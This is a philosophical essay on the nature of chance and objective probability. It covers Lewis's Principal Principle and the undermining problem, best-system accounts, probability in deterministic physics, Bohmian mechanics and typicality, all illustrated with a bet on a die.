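Comparing risks causes more trouble. The natural rule is that one outcome is riskier than another if it happens in a closer possible world. But no world is closer to the actual world than itself, so the rule makes anything bad that really happens maximally risky. If a fair die lands on six, the rule implies that a six was riskier than any other face. Philip Ebert, Martin Smith and Ian Durbach point out that, on this rule, someone about to drill into an old wall cannot judge the risk of asbestos without taking a view on whether the wall contains any.

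Grossi accepts these consequences. He argues that if someone gets shot, they were not safe from being shot, whatever the evidence suggested beforehand, and that risk is the opposite of safety. He thinks the consequences seem absurd because people confuse modal risk with probabilistic risk, and he recommends keeping both concepts. This is sensible, because the modal account treats a probability of 1/6 the same as any other probability above zero. Suppose the player had used a die with 1,000 faces, losing £100 on one of them and winning £10 on the rest. A slight turn of the wrist could still have produced the losing face, so this bet is also risky on the modal account, although its expected value is a gain of £9.89 and the friend would probably have told the player to take it.

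## Lewis's account of chance

In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, David Lewis (1980) started from the link between chance and confidence that propensity theories leave unexplained. He agreed with de Finetti that probability is a measure of reasonable belief, but he did not think that this ruled out chances, because it is reasonable to believe that any tritium atom has a certain chance of decaying within a year. He first asked what someone who knows the chance of an outcome should believe about that outcome, not what chance consists of. He held that the answer is our best guide to what chance is.

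He put this as a series of questions about a coin, but they apply equally well to the die. If the player is sure that the chance of a six is 1/6 and knows nothing else relevant, the player's credence in a six should be 1/6. Now suppose the player learns that the die landed six in 25 of its last 100 throws, but remains sure that the chance is 1/6. The credence should still be 1/6, because past throws bear on the next one only as evidence about the chance. Finally, suppose the die has landed, and a witness who is right nine times in ten about whether a die shows a six reports a six. The player's credence should then rise to 9/14, or about 64 per cent, although the chance before the throw was 1/6.

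### The Principal Principle

Lewis generalized these answers in a rule that he called the Principal Principle, because it seemed to him to capture "all we know about chance":

C(A | XE) = x

Lewis's Principal Principle requires the credence that C assigns to A, given X and E, to equal x. Here C is a reasonable initial credence function, meaning the credences a reasonable person could have before receiving any evidence. A is a possible event, such as a die showing a six, and X is the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x. E is any further information that is compatible with X and admissible at that time.

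In the bet on the die, the time is the moment when the player accepts, x is 1/6, and E is everything the player knows about the die and its earlier throws. The player's credence in a six should then be 1/6, which gives the expected loss of £8.33. If the player is unsure of the chance, the credence should be an average of the possible chances, weighted by the player's credence in each. Someone with a credence of 3/5 that the chance is 1/6 and 2/5 that it is 1/4 should have a credence of 1/5 in a six, which makes the expected loss £12.

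Lewis had no exact definition of "admissible", but his idea was that admissible evidence affects credence in an outcome only by affecting credence in its chance. Such evidence adds nothing once the chance is known, just as the suspect's fingerprints on the trigger add nothing once a court knows that the suspect fired the gun. The history of the world up to the time in question is normally admissible, including every detail of the die, the hand and the table. So is information about how chances depend on history, such as the statement that any die with a certain structure has a 1/6 chance of landing six. The witness's report is inadmissible because it bears directly on the result. Lewis also allowed for exceptions in which some facts about the past would reveal the result, as they would if a time traveller had already seen the throw and talked about it.

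Chances in this theory change with time. In one of Lewis's examples, someone enters a labyrinth at 11:00, choosing each turn by tossing a coin, with a 42 per cent chance of reaching the centre by noon. After some bad turns, the chance at 11:30 is 26 per cent. By 11:45 it is 78 per cent, and at 11:49 the person arrives and it becomes 100 per cent permanently. People can still say afterwards that the chance was 42 per cent, since everyone understands this to mean the chance at the start. The friend's remark likewise refers to the chance when the player accepted the bet.

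Whether that chance was 1/6 depends on physics. Lewis thought that a coin toss involves genuine chance, because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break at random, and he gave radioactive decay as an alternative example for anyone who doubted this. In a deterministic world, the earlier history and the laws together imply that the die will show a two, so if both are admissible, the chance of a six was 0.

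The Principle implies that chances obey the axioms of probability, because reasonable credences obey them and, by the Principle, chances are what reasonable credences become given the history of the world and the truth about how chance works. Propensity theorists could not take this for granted after Humphreys's paradox. The Principle also lets people learn about chances from results. Suppose someone is undecided whether a die's chance of landing six is 1/6 or 1/4, and then sees 100 sixes in 600 throws. By the Principle, their credence in such a run should have been about 186,000 times as high on the first hypothesis as on the second, so they should now be almost certain that the chance is 1/6. The Principle is the connecting rule that, as Schwarz pointed out, believers in chance have to add.

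### Chance as part of the best summary

A rule about what to believe leaves open what in the world makes a chance 1/6. Lewis wanted an answer compatible with a doctrine he named after the philosopher David Hume, on which all the facts about a world are determined by particular facts about what happens where and when. Two worlds that match in all those particular facts also match in their laws and chances. Khawaja (2022), in *Rationalizing the Principal Principle for Non-Humean Chance*, describes the alternative as treating chances as irreducible features of the world, such as brute propensities.

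Lewis already had an account of laws that suited the doctrine. On this account, the best system is the true theory of the world that best balances simplicity against strength, which is the amount of information it gives. The laws of nature are the regularities that follow from the best system. Lewis later extended the account to chance. *How to be Humean* explains that the laws and chances then form a package that reduces "only all at once" to the pattern of events. Theories that contain chances are also judged by their fit, which is the probability they give to the actual course of history.

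In a small world whose entire history consists of 6,000 throws of dice, of which 1,003 are sixes, a complete list of the results is as strong and accurate as a theory can be, but far from simple. "Every throw shows a number from one to six" is simple but gives little information. "Each throw has an independent chance of 1/6 of landing six" is nearly as simple and much more informative. Changing the chance to 1/2 would make the actual sequence of sixes and other results about 10^630 times less probable. Changing it to 1,003/6,000, the exact frequency, would make the sequence about half of one per cent more probable, which hardly seems to justify a less simple number. So the chance of a six on each single throw in this world is plausibly 1/6.

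Lewis's account avoids some of the worst results of identifying probability with actual frequency. A coin that someone tosses once and then melts down can have a 1/2 chance of landing heads, because the best system also covers other symmetrical objects. An atom's chance of surviving half a half-life can be 1/√2, an irrational number, because that value follows from the simplest law of decay. Oganesson can have a definite half-life even though few of its atoms have ever decayed, if the best system covers nuclei in general. No one has to pick a reference class for the player's throw, because the best system already classifies throws.

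However, the account depends on standards of simplicity and strength, and people may disagree about those standards. *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (Brown and Ben Porath, 2020) describes best-system laws and probabilities as our systematization of the world, not strict representations of it. Lewis hoped that one system would be so far ahead of its rivals that it would be best by any reasonable standards. That seems likely for the choice between 1/6 and 1/2 above, but less likely for a world with very few events.

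Jenann Ismael (2011) raises a more basic difficulty in *A Modest Proposal About Chance*. By the ordinary logic of chance, any pattern of events is compatible with many different chances, so chance seems too loosely tied to events to reduce to them. But it also seems too closely tied to events to be something separate. Once a coin has landed heads, it makes no sense to say that it still has a chance of having landed tails. If chance were a separate quantity like mass, it should be able to have any value after the toss. A defender of the best system has to deny that chance is as loosely tied to events as it seems.

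### Four tosses of a coin

This denial leads to a contradiction with the Principal Principle, as Lewis had noticed as early as 1980. If the chances depend on the whole pattern of events, including future ones, there is usually some chance of a future that would make the chances themselves different. Lewis later called the contradiction the "big bad bug".

A small example is a world whose whole history consists of four coin tosses, which land heads, tails, heads, tails. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the chance of heads on each toss be 1/2, the actual frequency of heads, and let the tosses be independent. Call this theory of chance T.

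1. Before the first toss, the chance of four heads according to T is (1/2)^4, or 1/16.
2. By the Principal Principle, someone who knows that T is true should have a credence of 1/16 in four heads.
3. If the coin landed heads four times, the frequency of heads would be 1. The chance of heads would then also be 1, and T would be false.
4. Four heads is therefore incompatible with T, so someone who knows that T is true should have a credence of 0 in four heads.

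The same credence has to be both 1/16 and 0. T is compatible with only the 6 of the 16 possible sequences that have exactly two heads, so T implies that its own chance of being true was 3/8.

A longer history and a proper best system make the conflict much smaller. Suppose there are 6,000 tosses, and 1/2 remains the best choice as long as the share of heads is between 45 and 55 per cent. If the chance is 1/2, the chance of a share outside that range is about one in a hundred trillion. The difference between that number and zero is too small to matter in practice, but one credence still cannot have both values. *Chance Debugged* (2021) describes the same problem for tritium, whose half-life is 12.32 years. Some futures that have a chance of happening would give tritium a different half-life. Believers in irreducible propensities avoid this problem because they can say that a coin with a 1/2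 chance of heads might land heads on every toss there ever is.

### The revised principle and its price

Lewis, Ned Hall and Michael Thau published a solution in the same issue of the journal *Mind* in 1994. They located the fault in the second step. T summarizes the whole history of the world, so anyone who knows T knows something about how the remaining tosses will go, and that information is not fully admissible. The revised rule, known as the New Principle, takes this into account:

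C(A | HT) = P(A | T)

H is the history of the world so far, and P gives the chances at that moment according to T. The old rule would have P(A), the chance of A, on the right-hand side. The new one has the chance of A *given that T is true*. For someone who knows T, the two rules give the following credences in the four-toss world:

| Event | Old principle | New Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first toss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
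| Exactly two heads in all | 3/8 | 1 |
| Four heads | 1/16 | 0 |
| Heads on the second toss, after heads on the first | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Heads on the third toss, after heads on the first two | 1/2 | 0 |

The contradiction is gone because the chance of four heads given T is 0. The drawback, shown in the fourth row, is that after one head, someone who knows that the chance of heads is 1/2 must be only 1/3 confident of heads on the second toss. This is because three sequences that begin with heads contain exactly two heads, and only one of them has heads on the second toss. They could also profit by betting on tails at even odds after the first head, which is the sort of gambling system that von Mises wanted to exclude.

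Lewis accepted this. He concluded that nothing perfectly deserves the name "chance", but that best-system chances come close enough, and very close in a large world. With 3,000 heads in 6,000 tosses, the credence in heads after one head would be 2,999/5,999, or about 0.4999. Others thought he had conceded too much. Ismael's *Raid! Dissolving the Big, Bad Bug* argues that the revision is unnecessary, because a person can use a chance as a guide without treating the whole theory of chance as evidence. Vranas, in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?*, questioned whether the original principle contradicts Lewis's Humean doctrine at all. Even so, the 1/3 is informative, because if 1/2 described only the coin and the way someone tosses it, knowing it would not make tails more probable after heads.

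### Papineau's two links

One can still ask why a rational person should obey either version of the principle. In *Many Minds are No Worse than One* (1996), the philosopher David Papineau distinguished two ways people use objective probabilities. The first is the inferential link, by which people infer chances from frequencies. When about a sixth of the throws in a series are sixes, they take this as evidence that the chance of a six is about 1/6. The second is the decision-theoretic link, by which a rational person uses chances to calculate the expected value of each option and chooses the option with the highest.

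Papineau complained that philosophers had no agreed justification for the second link. Price (2008) quotes his reasoning in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. People want good results, and a result that was objectively probable but didn't happen is no use to them. Papineau therefore asked why it is sensible to choose the action that makes a good result probable. He thought there was "no good answer", and that many philosophers just accepted the rule as a basic fact about rationality.

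The bet on the die illustrates the difficulty. The player wanted £10 and got it, and following the friend's advice would have left the player £10 poorer. Appealing to the long run does not help someone who bets only once. Even 600 bets are only very *likely* to lose money, so the player can ask why that likelihood should count. The inferential link has a similar gap. A hundred sixes in 600 throws could be a fluke whatever the chance of a six is, and calling the fluke improbable helps only if improbable things deserve little credence. The Principal Principle would close both gaps, and Brown and Ben Porath note that the philosopher David Wallace uses it for both. But Papineau's complaint then applies to the Principle instead.

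Price denies that there is a gap between accepting a probability and using it in one's decisions. He imagines people who mark drinking water on their maps with blue lines. Nobody needs to explain why a thirsty person should walk towards the blue lines, because that is what the lines are for. On this view, probability statements are maps for making decisions under uncertainty, and to accept that the probability of a six is 1/6 is already to use 1/6 in one's decisions. This makes the friend's remark more like advice, which removes the puzzle. It remains an open question whether probability statements correspond to any one kind of thing in the world, as lines for water do and marks for food perhaps do not.

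### Can the Principle be justified?

Hall regards the Principal Principle as true by definition, because guiding credence is part of what "chance" means. Michael Strevens argued in 1999 that a definition can't justify the principle. Anyone may define chance as whatever it is rational to match one's credences to, but they must then show that the world contains such a thing. Strevens compared the problem to Hume's problem of induction, the difficulty of proving that the future will resemble the past, and concluded that mathematics and logic alone could not solve either one. This seems right as far as it goes, since calling the 1/6 a chance does not give a player any reason to use it.

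Carl Hoefer also rejects the idea that the Principle defines chance, but he thinks someone who takes chances to be patterns in actual events can justify the Principle. The main reason is that such chances must be close to actual frequencies wherever there are many trials. Suppose someone must set one price for a ticket that pays £110 on a six, and must buy or sell at that price on each of 6,000 throws, of which 1,000 are sixes. At £18.33, a sixth of £110, they will break even. If they set the price at £10, as the player in effect did, they can lose £50,000.

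Hoefer's argument is a good one for using 1/6 throughout the series, but the player made a single bet. To apply it to one throw, the player has to assume that this throw is no different from the others as far as anyone can tell, like one ball from an urn of 6,000. The player also has to infer the frequencies in the series from past throws, which requires induction. So the argument only reduces the mystery. By contrast, if a chance is an irreducible propensity, no particular frequency has to accompany it, and even the argument about the series requires assuming that improbable frequencies deserve little credence.

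In *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*, Barrett and Chen (2025) give a derivation that makes the necessary assumptions explicit. They replace the usual law, that each throw has an independent 1/6 chance of a six, with a law about the whole infinite sequence of throws. The sequence must have a limiting frequency of sixes of 1/6, and it must be random in the mathematician Per Martin-Löf's sense, which excludes every pattern that a computer could detect. Suppose someone is certain of this law and their credences given the law are exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, those credences are a weighted average over possible limiting frequencies. Since the law implies a limit of 1/6, all the weight must be on 1/6, so the person's credence in a six is 1/6 on every throw, whatever the earlier results.

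The usual law would not be enough, because it implies only that the limit has probability 1 of being 1/6. Going from probability 1 to certainty would require the Principal Principle, which would make the argument circular. The new law still permits any finite run, even a million sixes at the start. For finite histories, the derivation gives an approximate version of the Principle, with an error that approaches zero as the history gets longer.

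The proof is sound, but it assumes exchangeability, which Barrett and Chen regard as a form of induction that needs no special defence. In effect, they show that someone who accepts induction and this kind of law must accept the Principle, which is consistent with what Strevens said. Physicists who call a process random probably don't mean to say anything about an infinite sequence, or to declare an endless run of sixes physically impossible.

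Wayne Myrvold avoids the problem in another way. He doubts that chances, as features of the world, could constrain what anyone should believe. In his view the Principle connects a person's beliefs about chances with their beliefs about outcomes, and is "not really about chances" (quoted by Brown and Ben Porath). A person who believed that the chance of a six was 1/6 but was 1/2 confident of a six would have beliefs that didn't fit together, whether or not chances existed. This makes the Principle easier to accept, but the Principle then offers no support for the existence of chances. Brown and Ben Porath add that a subjectivist can ignore the dispute. Without chances, Papineau's two links become a single link from frequencies to credences. Simon Saunders and Wallace, however, think that many-worlds quantum theory supplies the missing justification.

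### Is a fact about everything a fact about this throw?

If the best-system account is correct, the friend's remark is true and describes the physical world. But it is true because of what happens throughout history, most of which has nothing to do with the player. Ismael explains that, on this account, saying a photon has a 0.99 chance of passing through a filter means that the best overall summary of actual events implies that it has that chance.

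A fact about one thing can depend on other things. A man may be the tallest person in his village only because everyone else is shorter, and it is still a fact about him. But to predict whether he will hit his head on a doorway, we need to know his height, not how he compares with his neighbours. Similarly, the player wants to know how strongly this die, thrown in this way, tends to land six, but the best system gives the place of such throws in a larger pattern. It is also harder to explain the pattern by the chances if the pattern makes the chances what they are. Someone who doubts that there are any such tendencies will reply that there is nothing to know beyond the pattern.

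In the four-toss world, the coin landed heads, tails, heads, tails, so a £10 bet on tails at even odds was fair on the first toss. If the last toss had landed heads, the chance of heads on the first toss would have been 3/4. The same bet would then have had an expected loss of £5, even though the coin, the first toss and everything before it would have been the same. In a world with as many events as ours, one toss would not change the best system, but a large enough difference in distant or future events would. A propensity theorist, who looks only at the conditions in which the first toss took place, would say that the bet was equally risky whichever way the last toss landed.

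## Probability in deterministic physics

Lewis and Popper disagreed about what chances are, but both thought that the only chances in a deterministic world would be 0 and 1. Yet physicists and biologists use probabilities in theories whose underlying laws are deterministic, or very nearly so. In *Determinism and Chance* (2001), Barry Loewer sets out the argument that these probabilities cannot be physical facts. In a deterministic world, the laws and the initial state of the universe together imply every fact that the theory can express. Someone who knew both would know that the player's die was going to show a two, and there would be no further fact for the 1/6 to describe.

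Laplace held that probability in a deterministic world measures ignorance. *Typical Quantum States of the Universe are Observationally Indistinguishable* (2024) describes a coin-flipping experiment in which half of the possible exact starting states are certain to produce tails and the other half are certain not to. An observer who knows only that the coin started in one of these states will assign tails a probability of 1/2, which for Laplace describes the observer's incomplete knowledge.

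### Ignorance does not melt ice

Statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the motions of molecules, is a hard case for this view. For every motion Newton's laws allow, they also allow the reverse. An ice cube in warm water melts, but some arrangements of the molecules would make it grow while the water around it got warmer. Physicists explain why nobody sees this by saying such arrangements are extremely improbable. Loewer asks how this can explain what the ice does if "improbable" describes only what people expect. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in *Three Roads to Objective Probability*, adds that lukewarm water did not spontaneously freeze even before there were any beliefs.

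A defender of Laplace can reply that the actual positions and velocities of the molecules made the ice melt, and that probability comes in only when people say what they expected. This answer is reasonable for one ice cube, but it works less well for the generalization that ice in warm water melts, which people use to predict what new ice cubes will do. The laws of motion do not imply this generalization, because they allow exceptions, and Loewer finds it incredible that anyone's degrees of belief could make the generalization a law.

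It is also unclear which probabilities express ignorance. In *Probability in Deterministic Physics*, Jenann Ismael imagines a dinner guest who doesn't know what the hosts will serve. The guest could divide credence equally among all the recipes in the cookbook. But dividing it equally between "sea bass on quinoa pilaf" and "anything else" would express quite specific information about the menu.

Continuous quantities raise the same problem. Suppose a wheel will make between 20 and 40 turns, and steady friction makes the number of turns proportional to the square of the starting speed. Someone who spreads their credence evenly over the number of turns will be 50 per cent confident that the wheel makes fewer than 30, but someone who spreads it evenly over the starting speed will be 54 per cent confident.

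### Poincaré's wheel

For some questions about a roulette wheel, the choice of probability distribution over initial conditions hardly matters. The mathematician Henri Poincaré was among those who used this fact to explain the probability of red, an approach now known as the method of arbitrary functions.

Suppose the number of turns alone determines the colour at the pointer, and the croupier tends to spin hard. The density of the number of turns, *x*, rises in a straight line from zero at 20 turns to its highest value at 40:

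density at *x* = (*x* − 20)/200

If one half of the wheel is red and the other black, and red comes first in each turn, the density is always a little higher over the black half that follows. Black's probability therefore exceeds red's by 1/800 in each turn and by 1/40 over all 20 turns, so red's total probability is 48.75 per cent. If the wheel has 36 alternating sectors, the density rises much less between a red sector and the next black one. The total difference falls to 1/720, and red's probability is 49.93 per cent.

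Other ways of spinning give the following results:

| How the croupier spins | Red's share, two halves | Red's share, 36 sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread over the number of turns | 50.00% | 50.00% |
| Density rising from 20 turns to 40 | 48.75% | 49.93% |
| Evenly spread over starting speeds | 50.22% | 50.01% |
| Always between 30 and 30 1/36 turns | 100% | 100% |

With 36 sectors, all the smooth densities give red a probability of almost exactly one half. Only a croupier with superhuman control could make it much higher or lower. If every sixth sector is red and the others are black, the rising density gives red a probability of 16.55 per cent, close to the 1/6 in the bet on the die.

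Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, calls a process microconstant if, within every small range of starting conditions, the same proportion leads to a given result. He calls that proportion the strike ratio. When a wheel with red sections is spun, the strike ratio for red depends only on the wheel and the laws of motion, so one might identify it with the probability of red.

This argument holds only if the density for the croupier's spins is smooth enough. As the last line of the table shows, some densities give red a share far from its strike ratio. The mathematician Eberhard Hopf showed that the faster the wheel spins, the less smooth the density has to be, and that in the limit of infinite speed any density will do. But Strevens objects that real croupiers do not spin the wheel infinitely fast, and it is hard to see why a wheel's behaviour at impossible speeds should matter at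 ordinary ones.

### Smooth spins without a prior probability

The density of the croupier's spins looks like a probability distribution. If it is one, the method derives the probability of red from another probability, and anyone who doubts that a deterministic world contains probabilities will ask where that one came from. Strevens therefore replaces it with frequencies. On his account, red has a probability equal to its strike ratio if:

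1. the wheel is microconstant for red;
2. in nearly all long series of actual spins, a graph of how often each speed occurs is smooth; and
3. this smoothness is robust, meaning that further spins, or the same spins in slightly different circumstances, would very likely have been smooth too.

The third condition distinguishes probabilities from accidental frequencies. Strevens imagines a country that has 200 presidents before it disappears, 20 of them called James. Nobody thinks more elections would have tended to produce 10 per cent Jameses. By contrast, 500 more spins of the wheel would very likely have given about half red, because of how human arms and wheels work.

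"Very likely" and "nearly all" seem to bring probability back. Strevens answers that "very likely" here means "in nearly all of the closest possible worlds", by an ordinary measure of quantities such as time and distance. He is sure that additional spins would have been smooth, but not at all sure that there is any physical probability distribution over the ways someone might have come to make them, so he concludes that the first claim cannot depend on the second. This shows that he is not relying on a hidden chance, but it doesn't explain why someone should ignore the few worlds in which the spins are not smooth. The natural answer is that those worlds are improbable.

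A tumbling die is more complicated than a wheel, but the same explanation plausibly applies. On the modal account of risk, the bet was risky because a six could easily have happened. The explanation adds a number to this account, since about a sixth of the throws very slightly different from the player's would have shown a six. This proportion is a fact about the die, the hand and the table, and it is compatible with the actual throw being certain to show a two. The proportion again depends on how one measures differences between throws, but almost any ordinary measure will give about a sixth.

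### A probability for the whole universe

Statistical mechanics usually begins with a measure over complete states. The complete state of *N* particles consists of 6*N* numbers, three for each particle's position and three for its momentum. Physicists represent each state as a point in a 6*N*-dimensional space, called phase space, and compare sets of states by volume.

Ludwig Boltzmann realized that groups of states that look alike to us can take up very different volumes of the space of possible states. For a gas of 100 molecules that move independently, the states with every molecule in the left half of the box take up about one part in 10^30 of that space. Correia, Carvalho and de Oliveira (2026), in *Necessity of entanglement for the typicality argument in statistical mechanics*, describe how, as the number of particles *N* grows, most states have nearly the same large-scale properties,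 such as temperature and pressure, with differences that shrink in proportion to 1/√*N*. For 10^22 particles, the differences are about one part in 10^11.

Volume alone does not explain why ice melts. The laws work equally well in both directions of time, so the same reasoning wrongly implies that a half-melted ice cube was probably *more* melted an hour ago. The philosopher David Albert therefore formulates the theory with three postulates: Newton's laws; a universe that began in a state of very low entropy, which takes up a tiny part of phase space; and a uniform probability distribution over the exact states compatible with that beginning.

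Loewer argues that this distribution can be a best-system chance, in Lewis's sense, even though the laws are deterministic. Adding it to the laws makes the summary of the world only slightly more complicated but far more informative, since the laws of heat then follow almost exactly. He thinks Lewis missed this by assuming that chances always concern how the future develops from the past. In *Deterministic Chance* (2010), Luke Glynn similarly argues that the probabilities in the laws of the special sciences play the role of chances and should count as such, even in a deterministic world.

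Albert's distribution presumably assigns a six a probability close to 1/6 given a rough description of the die, the hand and the table, but it assigns 0 given their exact state. Calling the 1/6 a chance therefore requires treating the exact state as inadmissible when applying the Principal Principle, whereas Lewis normally counted every detail of the past as admissible. This is a considerable change, but it matches how people talk about risk, since nobody making a bet knows the exact state of the die.

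Because the universe began only once, it is harder to say what a probability distribution over its initial states describes. Loewer considers it part of a summary of what happened afterwards. He admits that some people will feel that such a widespread pattern needs an explanation and cannot serve as one.

### General and single-case probabilities

Ismael avoids starting from the initial state. In *A Modest Proposal About Chance*, she distinguishes two kinds of probability. A general probability applies to a class of events under a stated condition, such as a double six given a throw of two fair dice, and it does not change over time. A single-case probability, such as that of a double six on this throw of these dice today, mentions no condition and becomes 0 or 1 once the dice have landed. She defines chance, which is single-case, in terms of general probability:

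chance of *e* at time *t* = P(*e*, given everything that happened before *t*)

Here P is the general probability. In a deterministic world whose past is fully specified, this makes the chance of a six on the player's throw 0, as Lewis and Popper would have said. But the general probability of a six, given a throw of a fair die, is still 1/6.

Ismael thinks that even a deterministic theory must include general probabilities to be of any use. A physicist doing an experiment never knows the exact state of the universe, and the laws allow infinitely many futures compatible with what the physicist does know. In some of them a comet destroys the apparatus, and in others all the air gathers in one corner of the laboratory. The laws alone imply only that these futures are possible. The physicist ignores them because they have a low probability. Without a measure of probability, the theory would predict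 almost nothing and no experiment could support it.

This argument gives strong support to the claim that physicists need a measure, but weaker support to the claim that the measure describes a further physical fact. Ismael connects the measure to experience through frequencies in actual groups, such as tosses of American quarters, and leaves open whether one can analyse it in other terms. Her distinction also does not solve the reference class problem, since she calls the choice of a general probability for a particular event "highly nontrivial".

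### Bohmian mechanics

The bet on the atom seemed to avoid these difficulties, because on the textbook reading of quantum theory nothing determines when an atom decays. In Bohmian mechanics, which Louis de Broglie anticipated in 1927 and David Bohm developed in 1952, something does. Particles always have definite positions, and the wave function, which gives an amplitude to every possible arrangement of them, determines how they move. Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality*, give the law of motion, which one can write as:

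velocity of particle *k* = (ħ/*m*) × Im(∇Ψ/Ψ)

Ψ is the wave function at the particles' actual positions, ∇Ψ is its rate of change as particle *k* moves, *m* is the particle's mass, ħ is a constant of nature, and "Im" means the imaginary part of a complex number. The wave function changes deterministically and never collapses.

Measuring spin shows how apparent randomness arises. Magnets deflect a particle up or down. Suppose the Born rule gives each result a probability of 1/2. In a simple symmetrical case, a particle that starts in the top half of its wave packet goes up, and one that starts in the bottom half goes down. If the Born rule gave "up" a probability of 1/6, only particles that started in the top sixth, measured by squared amplitude, would go up. Similarly, the exact positions of the particles in and around the player's atom already determined that it would survive.

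Bohmians recover the Born rule by postulating that the initial particle positions follow the squared amplitude of the wave function. The law of motion then preserves this match at all later times. A better camera could help someone predict the roll of a die, but no instrument can reduce ignorance of these positions past a certain limit. Loewer explains that, for someone whose credences match the squared amplitude, the laws preserve exactly the uncertainty that ordinary quantum theory requires.

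### What Bell's theorem costs

In 1964 John Bell proved that a theory of this kind must give something up. A later version of the theorem can be described as a game. Two experimenters, far apart, each receive one particle from a pair. Each chooses at random between measurements A and B, and gets +1 or −1. They win a round if their results match, except that when both choose B they win if the results differ.

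Suppose each particle carries a fixed answer for both measurements, and neither experimenter's choice affects the other particle. If the answers match for A and A, for A and B, and for B and A, they must also match for B and B. The experimenters can therefore win for at most three of the four combinations, or 75 per cent of the time. Quantum theory allows them to win about 85 per cent of the time, and experiments agree. Tadaki (2025), in *An analysis of Wigner's friend in the framework of quantum mechanics*, describes the 75 per cent limit as a consequence of "local realism", which quantum mechanics violates.

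Bohmian mechanics is nonlocal, because one particle's velocity depends on where the other particles are at that instant, however distant they are. Nobody can use this dependence to send a message if the initial positions follow the Born rule, but it fits badly with relativity, in which distant events have no unique order in time. The results of spin measurements also depend on the apparatus. If the experimenter reverses the magnets in the symmetrical case, a particle in the top half still goes up, but upward motion now counts as the opposite spin.

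Because of these difficulties, one cannot restore determinism to quantum theory simply by adding unnoticed local causes. But they are not a decisive argument for randomness, since theories with random collapse also have trouble with pairs of particles that are far apart.

Landsman's *Bohmian mechanics is not deterministic* (2022) makes a different objection. When someone tosses a coin repeatedly, movements of the wrist and thumb sample different starting conditions. No comparable physical process samples the initial positions of all the particles in the universe, which are fixed once. Landsman denies that the supposed randomness of these positions can cause randomness in later measurements.

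### Typical behaviour

In 1992, Detlef Dürr, Sheldon Goldstein and Nino Zanghì proposed that the measure over initial positions is used to define which behaviour is typical, and is not a probability. Behaviour is typical if it occurs for all but a very small share of the possible initial states. This definition does not require imagining that the universe was drawn at random.

Maudlin explains the idea with a Galton board, on which a ball falls through rows of pins and bounces left or right at each pin it hits. The ball's starting position determines its whole path. Very plausibly, a ball on an infinitely long board would go right half the time from every starting position outside a set of measure zero. Any other measure with the same measure-zero sets gives the same result, so the result does not depend on choosing the right measure.

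With a finite board the choice matters more, though still not much. Suppose "typical" means true of all but one in 100 million starting positions. If successive bounces behave independently, the typical share of bounces to the right on a board of 20,000 rows is between about 48 and 52 per cent. With only 20 rows, this standard doesn't rule out any share, because even a run of 20 bounces to the right occurs for about one in a million starting positions, which is more than the one in 100 million that can be excluded.

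This argument depends on motion. Maudlin imagines a planet covered in closed boxes, each containing a fair die that nothing has ever disturbed. Newton's laws imply nothing about how many of these dice show a six. After an earthquake shakes the boxes, about a sixth of the dice should show a six, and the share would be different if the dice were loaded.

This approach gives no probability to a single event. Neither going right nor going left at the eighth pin is typical for the ball. Maudlin says that a 50 per cent chance for one coin toss can only be shorthand for saying that the toss belongs to a natural group in which about half heads is typical, and that there is no reason to think this toss special. The friend's remark about the die would be shorthand of the same kind. This is close to von Mises's account of collectives, but here the laws of motion explain the frequency. Maudlin thinks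 that science loses nothing by this, because people can test a probability only with many trials. That may be true, but a player who wants to know about one throw still has to decide that the throw is not special.

Loewer suspects that typicality is probability under another name, since it guides belief in the same way. He remarks that the word cannot have the sense it has in "chicken paprika is a typical Hungarian dish." Deutsch shares his suspicion. Maudlin replies that typicality requires only a rough division of sets of states into large and small, which many different measures share. He is right that this is less than a probability distribution, but the claim that atypical states are few does not by itself give anyone a reason to expect ours to be typical. To get that reason, one has to treat a small set as an improbable one or add a new principle that justifies the same expectation.

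### Writing typicality into a law

Barrett and colleagues think the problem starts with the phrase "a typical state". If a typical state were defined as one that lies outside every set of measure zero, no state would be typical, because each state belongs to the set that contains only itself, and that set has measure zero.

Their solution is to count only those sets that a computer program could describe. Martin-Löf's 1966 definition of randomness does this with tests. Each test is a computable list of regions whose measures are at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and a state fails the test if it lies in all of them. The exact centre of a bell curve fails, for example, because a program can list smaller and smaller regions around it. A state is random if it passes every test, and almost all states do. Tadaki notes that Martin-Löf's definition also repaired a defect in von Mises's collectives,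 some of which do not look random.

Barrett and colleagues replace the Bohmian postulate about initial positions with a law requiring the universe's initial arrangement of particles to be random in this sense, relative to the squared amplitude. They prove that any computable sequence of measurements gives a random sequence of results. If the experimenter repeats the same measurement forever on independent, identically prepared atoms, the frequency of decay is certain to approach the Born rule's value. The usual postulate implies this only with probability 1.

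The restriction to computable sequences is necessary because someone who knew every particle's exact position could choose the direction of each spin measurement so that the result was always "up". Barrett and colleagues answer that no programmable experiment could do this, since the choices would depend on information that no program could generate.

Their law is a definite statement about the world that doesn't mention chance, which answers the complaint that "typical" is vague. Its implications for experience are more limited. Like Barrett and Chen's similar law for throws of a die, it permits any finite run of results that the Born rule allows, and it supports a credence of 1/6 in one atom's decay only for someone whose credences are exchangeable.

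### From atoms to coins

The probabilities for a die and an atom may be more closely connected than these theories suggest. In *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, Albrecht and Phillips (2012) argue that every successful practical use of probability originates in quantum fluctuations, often ones that physical processes have magnified. In their model of a coin toss, random molecular motion in the nerves, which they argue is quantum in origin, makes the timing uncertain by about a thousandth of a second. If the coin spins fast enough, this uncertainty determines whether it lands heads or tails.

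The size of the effect depends on the toss. A coin that turns 40 times a second rotates only about 14 degrees in a thousandth of a second, so a slow toss would need other sources of variation. Some uses of probability, such as a bet on an unknown digit of π, also do not seem to involve fluctuations in the thing itself. Albrecht and Phillips claim that equal probabilities for an unknown bit of information, for example, are justified when a physical process connects quantum fluctuations to that bit, not that every credence has a quantum origin. They therefore question arguments in cosmology that use probabilities with no such origin.

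If they are right and quantum theory is stochastic, random events in the player's nerves gave the six a real chance of about 1/6 when the player accepted the bet. In Bohmian mechanics, those events too depend on the particles' initial positions, so the 1/6 for the die comes from the same measure as the 1/6 for the atom.

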